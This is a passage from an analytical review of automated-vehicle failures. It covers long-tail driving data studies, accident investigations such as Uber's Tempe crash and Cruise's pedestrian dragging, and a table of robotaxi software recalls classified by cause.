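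After training on 50,000 examples, the model's paths strayed further from the human driver's in the two scene types missing from its training than in similar types it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the gap shrank rapidly, and the model did better at highway obstacles than in the similar scenes. Zheng and colleagues think it learned high-speed driving from some examples and steering around obstacles at low speed from others, and combined the two.

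This makes it harder to say what training data cover. A type of scene can be missing from the data and still cause no extra trouble if the model has learned the parts separately. But learning the parts isn't always enough, as with Koopman's example of a stop sign in a construction worker's hand.

According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), a planner called STR2 got the best results on ordinary scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of driving scenes, by using a larger model and more data. On a set of rare scenes, such as having to overtake an illegally parked car, STR2 was only slightly better than PDM-Closed, a much simpler planner with hand-written rules. *SAH-Drive* attributes this to the lack of rare scenes in nuPlan, but other causes are possible.

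But *RAD-LAD* (2026) gives another reason why a planner may fail in such scenes. It compares PDM-Closed with a planner called RAD, which differs mainly in being able to change lanes and replan. Both were close to human level on ordinary scenes. On hard ones, PDM-Closed fell short of the human driver by roughly twice as much as RAD did. Many of the hard scenes were therefore not especially complicated, and PDM-Closed failed because it had no suitable manoeuvre. That is a missing response rule, and more examples of parked cars wouldn't have helped. (PDM-Closed doesn't learn from data, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism and doesn't measure how common it is in learned systems.)

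### Where the largest errors occur

Many prediction studies report results for a "long tail", but *CDKFormer* (2025) notes that earlier studies chose the tail by how badly a model or a simple filter predicted each example. A tail chosen this way contains the largest errors by definition, whether or not the scenes were unusual.

*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) reports results for a model that makes six guesses about where a road user will go. The model's error is the average distance between the best guess and the real path. This error was 0.374 metres overall and 7.38 metres for the hardest 1% of examples, so the hardest 1% contributed about 20% of the total error.

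Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*, measured rarity and difficulty separately. They studied robots that travel among pedestrians, such as delivery robots, and trained a model on about 500 hours of video filmed by people walking through 30 cities. They called an episode rare if its combination of objects, positions and movements was among the most unusual 5%, and hard if the model's planned path was among the worst 3% on either of two error measures. About 4.9% of all episodes were hard.

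Only 24% of the hard episodes were rare, so about three quarters of the worst errors happened in fairly common kinds of scene. Crowds, traffic signs, and encounters with cyclists and scooters produced some of the recurring failures. Rare episodes were around six times as likely to be hard as common ones, but there were too few of them to account for most of the errors.

Xia and colleagues also report that 14% of rare episodes were hard. One of their two figures looks wrong, because the rare and hard groups are almost the same size, so the share of rare episodes that were hard should nearly equal the share of hard episodes that were rare. If 14% is correct, about 15% of hard episodes were rare, even less than reported.

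This study is the most direct evidence here against the idea that errors occur mostly in unusual scenes, but it has two serious limits. First, a path that differs from the one a person walked may still be safe. Second, neither group could include a situation that never occurred in the videos, so the study compares rare scenes with common ones and can't measure unspecified situations.

Simulated driving tests provide weaker evidence in the same direction. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), two versions of a driving model with extra training on rare scenes collided in 12.5% of tests at complex intersections. Neither collided in tests with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones. However, the sample may be tiny, because one crash in 18 runs would produce the average collision rate of 5.6%.

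### What more data does to the errors

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied how Waymo's models improve with size. They trained 84 models to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As they increased computing power, along with model size and data, the error fell along a power law towards a constant.

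The models also drove better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second scenes and counted a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve.

The results aren't broken down by how common the scenes are, so they don't show which scenes make up the constant at the bottom of the curve. Some of the constant may come from true unpredictability, since nobody can always know whether a driver ahead will turn. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect other causes, such as the limited dataset, overlapping examples, and the simplified description of each scene that the models received.

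Zheng and colleagues also found a power law. Planning error was proportional to *N*^(−0.188), where *N* is the number of training examples, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%. In simulation, though, the safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. They concluded that the choice of examples might matter more than the number.

Adding examples of two types of scene that the model handled badly reduced its planning error on both. One type was joining a highway from a side road, which had only 643 examples in a dataset of 2 million. Raising this to 2,569 while keeping the total the same cut the planning error for that type by about a quarter, from 0.786 to 0.593. According to the paper's power law, a similar cut in the overall error would need another 6 million examples. For the other type, going from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the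 error by a third.

Broader training data therefore works very well for a weakness that someone has already found. But the written rules cover joining a highway and only the training examples were scarce, so it is not an unspecified situation.

Extra training on difficult scenes can also make ordinary driving worse. When Xia and colleagues retrained their model only on hard episodes, its average error in hard test episodes fell from 0.286 to 0.230 metres, but its error over all test episodes rose from 0.094 to 0.121 metres. Hu and colleagues' concern about retraining was justified in this case, but simply mixing in random episodes solved the problem, with errors of 0.217 metres in hard episodes and 0.093 metres over all episodes.

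### The variety of real hazards

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of rare scenes from Waymo's driving records. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. For these scenes to cause half of a car's failures, the car would have to be about 3,300 times as likely to fail per mile in them as elsewhere.

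The benchmark has 4,021 clips. Some show animals, flooded roads or fires, but the selection rules also cover freeway merges, busy stop-sign intersections and hard-to-see pedestrians in bad weather. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups. Many of these are difficult versions of everyday tasks, and Waymo's engineers could search for most of them because they already had a description to search with.

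Human raters score three possible paths for each clip on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how closely its path follows one of them. The lowest score a model can get is 4. The published entries that Xu and colleagues describe scored between about 7.5 and 8.0. Xu and colleagues give no scores for the same models on ordinary driving, so the benchmark ranks models in rare scenes but doesn't show how much worse they do there.

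In *Systematizing the Unusual*, a paper for an international vehicle safety conference, Czarnecki (2026) looked for hazards far beyond one company's records. He combined a list of things found on and around roads with words such as "exploding", "unsecured" and "illegal", which gave hazards such as exploding manholes. He then searched for public videos and pictures of each hazard and added any new hazards he found.

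The catalogue has 347 hazards, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. It includes trailers that come loose, manhole covers thrown up by passing vehicles, and people riding on the outside of cars. Only about 100 came from the first round of word combinations, even with help from GPT-4 and GPT-5. The other 250 or so came from looking through recordings. This supports Koopman's complaint that people can only simulate what they have thought of.

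A hazard can be very rare for any one driver and still happen regularly across a city. New York's fire department was called to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, about one a day.

The catalogue can't show how often each hazard occurs, because people upload whatever is striking. Czarnecki found many videos of people surfing on cars, but recordings of an earthquake felt on a bridge are scarce. He expects many of the hazards to be difficult for current automated vehicles but didn't test any vehicles on them. The count of 347 depends on how finely he divided the hazards.

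### From a missed frame to a crash

Most perception tests score single pictures, but a driving system gets many pictures of the same pedestrian. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres to stop. The car covers the other 37 metres in 2.7 seconds, so at ten frames a second the system has about 26 frames in which to detect the pedestrian and still stop in time.

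If the camera software missed the pedestrian in 10% of frames, and each miss were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 26 frames would be 1 in 10^26. Tracking software also fills in short gaps by estimating where a person has moved since the last detection. Lidar and radar add more chances to detect the pedestrian, and neither depends on daylight. Madala and Do's pedestrian, whom the model missed in one frame, would therefore usually be in no danger.

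But misses are not independent. If dark clothing against a dark wall hides someone in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next. If one pedestrian in 100,000 were invisible to the camera software in every frame, these people would account for nearly all the crashes that the camera alone would cause, and the 10% miss rate would hardly matter. A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason, and heavy rain or fog can affect both cameras and lidar.

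This filtering removes most brief, random mistakes and leaves the persistent ones. Some persistent mistakes will come from unfamiliar objects or weather, which supports the claim about unspecified situations. Others can come from a lasting weakness in ordinary scenes, such as poor detection of people in dark clothes. A frame-by-frame error rate can't distinguish these causes, so testers would have to report how often a model misses the same person for two or three seconds, and in what kinds of scene.

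A car has much less time to react to partly hidden pedestrians. If someone steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car in the example can't stop in time even if it detects them immediately. At 30 km/h, it would need only about 10 metres to stop. The decisive mistake is driving past the van too fast. This is a planning error, and a car with a perfect detection score could still make it.

Simulation can include speed, braking and the reactions of other drivers, but simulated sensor data differ widely from real data, as *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) notes. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) reports that planners can quickly score near or above human level in simulation while dangerous rare failures go unnoticed. Research models also usually run without the safeguards of a deployed robotaxi, such as Waymo's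 separate onboard check of proposed paths or remote assistants, so they may fail tests that the complete system would pass. The complete system can also fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss, for example if the onboard check rejects a good path or a remote assistant gives bad advice.

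## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators have to consider the whole system, including the braking rules, the map, the remote assistants and, in some cars, the person who is supposed to watch the road. If they can get the car's records, they can also reconstruct what its software detected and predicted at each moment, and compare this with what it was required to do. Some of the most detailed reconstructions come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines probable causes but doesn't assign blame. Others come from the companies or consultants they hire, so they need more careful reading.

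### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

At about 10 pm on March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, streetlit road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car recorded no sensor failures and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It labelled each object, and most labels came with a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the earlier positions that the sensors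 had recorded. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
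| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it didn't assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to build up a history of that movement.

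About 1.5 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. The software then delayed its response by one second, as Uber required whenever a situation called for hard braking, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision within the limits Uber had set. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

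The delay probably made a large difference. The local police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. When the delay began, the car was roughly 22 metres from her. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

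The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs also contributed.

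The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which could support calling the situation unspecified. A person wheeling a bicycle also does not fit neatly under either label, "pedestrian" or "bicycle". After the crash, Uber changed the software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the updated software and found that it would have labelled the pedestrian correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

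But Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators had reported such pedestrians, and it trained operators to expect them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The crash happened within the ODD, which included urban roads at night at speeds up to 45 mph. As with Mars Polar Lander, people in the organisation understood the hazard, but the software requirements didn't address it.

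The Tempe crash is best described as a missing response rule, because the car detected something in the road for more than five seconds but had no adequate rule for predicting where it would go or for braking at a late stage. The car also made a perception error, as its label for the object kept changing. The NTSB attributes this to the general difficulty of identifying objects, which leaves open whether Uber's training data contained many people wheeling bicycles. The one-second delay best fits Leveson's account of software accidents, because the software did what Uber had designed it to do.

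### San Francisco, March 2023: the back of a bus

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus (one with two sections connected by a flexible joint) at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus had pulled out from a stop and then slowed down, which Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* calls "reasonable and predictable" behaviour.

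Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, explains the error. The robotaxi detected both sections of the bus at first. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front section from the robotaxi. The software kept predicting the hidden front's path and treated the rear as following it. When the bus slowed a few seconds later, the software still predicted that it would move forward, even though the rear section was slowing directly ahead, so the robotaxi braked too late.

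Cruise could reasonably argue that the situation was exceptional. Its cars had driven more than a million miles without a human on board and had never had another collision like it. Cruise also found in simulations that such a crash was extremely unlikely even in very similar conditions, because it depended on the positions of both vehicles, the robotaxi's speed and when the bus slowed. These details also belong in the description of the crash, since tests showed they affected how well the software performed.

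Cruise wrote that its cars met articulated buses every day. Braking for a slowing vehicle ahead is one of the most basic rules of driving, and the car would have braked earlier if its software had tracked only the back of the bus. The software made the mistake because it relied on a detailed model of how articulated buses move over what its sensors detected directly ahead.

A software release introduced the fault on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and Cruise installed a correction two days after the crash. An update can introduce a mistake without making a familiar situation unspecified, so this looks like an ordinary error. If Cruise's training data had very few buses with a hidden front section, it would also be an edge case in Koopman's sense, but we can't tell from the company's accounts.

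### San Francisco, October 2023: a pedestrian under the car

Cruise's second well-known accident was much worse. At 9:29 pm on October 2, 2023, one of its robotaxis and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan's driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres.

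The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident for Cruise. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis, along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise's conduct. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two documents and advised readers to assume that both showed Cruise in the best possible light.

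| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
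| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the robotaxi accelerated towards her while she was still in its lane. Koopman notes that this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to keep them safe. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and for the Nissan already pointed to a collision. But the software checked each path only against the robotaxi's own path, not against the other.

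After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. It braked at the last moment because it detected something in the road, but it did not identify it as her.

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent's analysis for Cruise concluded more cautiously that the collision might not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking would have prevented all contact if it had started by 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that, so a car that braked in response to a person being hit in the next lane would have had time. Exponent's comparison with people is more convincing. It expected that a human driver would need two to three seconds just to react to a surprise like this at night, and so would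 probably have hit her too.

Cruise did, however, have written rules for what its cars should do after a collision, which depended on where the impact was. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. A side impact allowed the car to pull over so that it wouldn't block traffic. The lidar sensors used by the collision software had only the woman's raised leg in view, and the software located her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software placed it in a different lane, so the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

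Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped because the software mistook a difference in wheel speeds for a mechanical fault. Without that error, the car could have dragged her up to 30 metres.

According to Koopman, some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called the accident an "edge case". Those descriptions are reasonable for the first impact. Few requirements or training sets are likely to include a person thrown by one car into the path of another, and the tracking system, which had worked well until then, failed during the sequence.

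The dragging is much harder to excuse in this way. Someone who has just been hit by a car is quite likely to be on the ground near or under it, and rules for the moments after a collision are meant to cover this situation. Exponent itself said that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking. NHTSA quotes Cruise's recall notice, which says the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

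The first impact and the dragging need separate findings. The first impact was arguably an unspecified situation, although the Nissan's driver was mainly to blame for it. The dragging involved a perception error, a map error and a missing response rule. The software treated any unidentified object it hit as a possible person, but it had no rule to keep the car still until it had located that person. Koopman argues that such a rule should apply before any movement, and that the car should have waited for a remote assistant.

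### Santa Monica, 2026: a child near a school

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It had turned left onto 24th Street when the girl crossed the street mid-block, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

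Waymo said that the child its car struck in Santa Monica "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. The company also said that the car braked hard, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her, and that a human driver could not have braked so fast (Cota-Robles, 2026, *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica*).

Nothing published so far suggests that the car failed to detect or identify her once she was in view. The dispute is over how fast it should have been going beforehand. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* points out that the school-zone limit is 15 mph and that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. NHTSA (2026) noted that the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

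Driving 2 mph slower might have kept the car from touching her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance a car needs to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from just under 16 mph, if it brakes equally hard. On those figures, a car doing 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. The speeds are Waymo's own and probably rounded, so this is only a rough guide. Waymo's comparison with a human driver has a weakness, because it covers only how fast the car braked. A careful person might have been driving more slowly past a row of double-parked cars outside a school, and would then have needed less skill with the brakes.

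The investigators are least likely to find that the situation was unspecified. The best argument for that finding is that nobody can write down a safe speed for every arrangement of parked cars and children, and the car's sensors couldn't detect a child behind an SUV. But engineers are familiar with sensor limits and hidden children. Children running out between parked cars are one reason school zones have low speed limits, and the car had just stopped outside the school. If the investigators decide that its speed was reasonable, the crash will count as another party's error, to the extent that a 9-year-old can be at fault. If they decide that it was too fast, the crash will count as an ordinary planning error, because the scene was foreseeable.

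The outcomes of the NHTSA and NTSB investigations are not yet certain. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation within days to assess whether the car had shown appropriate caution in those conditions, according to EVMagz (2026). The NTSB published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) on March 3 and still described those findings as preliminary in September.

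### Tesla's supervised software in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA also opened an investigation into a possible perception failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is sold to consumers, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The system is level 2, so a human driver was supposed to be supervising each time.

These scenes were arguably out of distribution. Dust and glare change the whole image, as the artificial fog did in Schmidt and colleagues' tests. Tesla's training data may have included few examples of a particular mixture of low sun and dust.

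Glare and fog are more naturally treated as ordinary scenes. The sun is low twice a day, every driver learns to slow down in fog, and Tesla's customers regularly drive in both. If glare simply blinds a camera, which ISO would call a performance insufficiency, training on more examples of glare may not help much. The car would instead need to recognise that it can't see well enough, and slow down or alert the driver. If that requirement was missing, these crashes would count, like the one in Tempe, as cases of missing response rules.

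The notice that opens an inquiry only lists the crashes and the question to be investigated, so it can't establish which of these explanations is right. The four crashes may have been ordinary perception failures, but their cause has not yet been determined. A driver who noticed the hazard in time could have braked, so the crashes also raise the same question about human supervision as the Tempe crash.

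### Counting causes

Most of these accidents had several causes, so it is difficult to say what share of failures each cause accounts for. In Tempe, an attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented the death or reduced the impact. If we count every cause that could have made the difference, the operator and the software's missing rule each account for 100% of the accident. The missing rule is left out if we count only the NTSB's probable cause, which was human inattention.

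The Cruise dragging can also be counted either as one accident, an extraordinary event in which a robotaxi behaved badly, or as at least three decisions: accelerating towards a pedestrian, not braking when another car hit her, and pulling over with her underneath. Only the second is a good candidate for an unspecified situation, and the third probably added most to her injuries. Engineers need to count decisions because each one needs a different remedy, but statistics are usually counts of accidents because that is what companies report.

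The Cruise robotaxi's collision with a bus shows that robotaxis don't fail only in situations nobody prepared them for, and the case of the woman thrown into a robotaxi's path makes it hard to claim that they fail only in familiar scenes. But these accidents can't show which kind of failure is more common, because they drew attention through a death, a serious injury, a recall or the involvement of a child. It is also easy in hindsight to write the missing requirement in each case.

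Uber's records suggest that such accidents are unusual. The NTSB found that between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, usually from behind, and in two, a passing pedestrian damaged it while it was stationary. The test vehicle hit something in only two. In one, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming car and steered into a parked one. In the other, the test vehicle struck a bent post that was leaning out of a bicycle lane.

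## What recalls and defect inquiries show

Recalls cover failures that hurt nobody, such as a robotaxi driving along a closed lane, as well as the injury crashes that accident investigators mostly study. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. The report, called a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it, must describe the defect, the danger it creates, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Outside bodies don't investigate most failures that hurt nobody, so the company's report is often the only public account of how the failure happened.

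A software recall rarely requires a garage visit, and the company has often updated its fleet before filing the recall. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates from May 2025 but covers Waymo software that predates a November 2024 release. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so the number of recalled vehicles mainly reflects the size of the fleet rather than the severity of the defect.

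Some of these reports contain more explanation than others. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. In the space for describing the defect, it explained the school bus failure clearly but wrote only one sentence about flooded roads. The flooded roads report also lacked a final remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended report.

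NHTSA can also open its own inquiry. It uses a preliminary evaluation to look into whether a defect may exist, and a recall query to check whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate.

### Recalls from 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main US recalls of automated driving systems up to early December 2026, excluding level 2 systems such as Tesla's. Pony.ai and Amazon's Zoox are robotaxi companies.

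| Recall | Trigger | Stated defect | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2022 | A test car hit a road divider and a sign | A diagnostic check could wrongly detect a location error and shut the system down | Ordinary error, in conventional software |
| Cruise, 2022 | Collision with an oncoming car during a left turn | Could wrongly predict an oncoming car's path | Ordinary error |
| Cruise, April 2023 | Collision with the back of an articulated bus | Wrongly predicted the bus's movement | Ordinary error |
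| Cruise, November 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | Could pull over after a collision when it should stay still | Missing response rule |
| Waymo, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle | Wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's movement | Unspecified situation |
| Waymo, June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Gave the pole too low a damage score; the map lacked the road's edge | Missing response rule |
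| Cruise, August 2024 | NHTSA inquiry into sudden braking | Could brake hard unexpectedly | Ordinary error |
| Zoox, 2025 | Motorcyclists ran into the back of braking cars | Could brake hard unexpectedly | Ordinary error |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Low-speed collisions with gates and chains | Could hit thin or hanging barriers | Ordinary error |
| Zoox, 2025 | Collision with a car in Las Vegas | Wrongly predicted the other car's movement | Ordinary error |
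| Zoox, 2025 | Collision with a scooter rider | Could move after a collision while a person was close by | Missing response rule |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Could move off before the bus's signals ended | Ordinary error |
| Zoox, December 2025 | Cars crossed lane lines near junctions | Could cross the centre line or block oncoming traffic | Ordinary error |
| Waymo, May 2026 | A car drove into a flooded road | Could slow for deep water but not stop | Missing response rule |
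| Waymo, June 2026 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Undetermined |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Ordinary error |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic | Could move off after first obeying a signal to stop | Missing response rule |

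The findings in the last column are judgements based on short descriptions, and some could reasonably go the other way, including the one on gates and chains. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars after collisions, says fix already in place* describes a series of collisions with these barriers. Drivers meet gates every day, but a thin chain across an entrance may be rare in training data and hard for a sensor to detect.

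### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at certain times and places where they were more likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 driving systems.

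Waymo had prepared for floods to some extent. A benchmark of rare scenes that its researchers published in 2025 includes flooded roads, and Waymo described the restrictions of April 20 as "additional", which suggests that it already had some. The car also detected the water, but it had no rule that made it stop.

Waymo said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways" but did not explain why speed matters. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous because another driver may hit the car from behind. The software may therefore have required stronger evidence of deep water before stopping there. If so, the designers had considered both dangers but weighed them incorrectly.

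The failure could also be partly a perception error. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of water much better than its depth, so the car may have classified the water as probably passable. ISO would call this a performance insufficiency. But a car that can't measure the depth can still wait or turn round, and a needless stop usually does much less harm than driving into a flood. So the response rule was the weak point, even if the sensors were working as well as they could.

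Waymo's first remedy narrowed the ODD through weather-related controls and map changes, without changing this rule. It was quick and probably prevents most such events, because heavy rain is usually forecast. But it would do little about a burst water main on a dry day, so a car that encountered one before Waymo finished the permanent remedy could make the same mistake again.

### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

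The construction-zone recall involved more cars, and its cause was less certain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones planned in advance. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

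Waymo wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Entering a recognised zone to avoid another hazard reflects a poor rule for choosing between dangers, whereas failing to recognise the zone is a perception error that a better rule wouldn't fix. Waymo stated that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, but it never separated the two causes for the Bay Area.

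The remedy addressed both causes, so it doesn't settle the question either. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also gave the cars better information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

Whichever cause mattered more, these were not unspecified situations, because road works are common on US freeways and road agencies mark them with standard signs and cones. The best counterargument is that every site is laid out differently, so the software may treat a gap between cones as an open lane where a driver would understand it at once. But Waymo hasn't published any evidence that the layout of these sites made its cars perform worse.

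Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, probably because cars with the same software reach the same closure and make the same mistake. The 13 events may therefore amount to only three or four independent failures, and counting them separately makes the defect look more varied than it was.

Waymo began to put its cars back on freeways on June 25. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and another three times on November 9. Cones marked the lanes that the three cars entered on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo had made a change three days earlier, on November 6, to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes.

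California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The department's examples included three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101, which Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to November 5. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to commercial service and driverless testing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

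Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets and filed a new recall on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, its cars entered closed lanes in unusual circumstances and this led to no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

"Unusual" may be fair if it means that the cars handled most closures correctly. Waymo hasn't said how many closed lanes its cars passed without trouble, so nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate or tell whether the June remedy reduced it. But Waymo had described nearly the same failure to NHTSA in June and changed its software to prevent it, so closed lanes can't count as an unspecified situation by October, and at least the later entries look like ordinary errors.

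### Officers directing traffic

Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

Reports differ on how many cars the November recalls covered. The Machine Record, which collects reports of AI incidents, found one article that put the number at 3,871, the same as in the June recall. Rivers gives 4,488 for each of the two recalls and cites the recall documents, so 4,488 is the better number.

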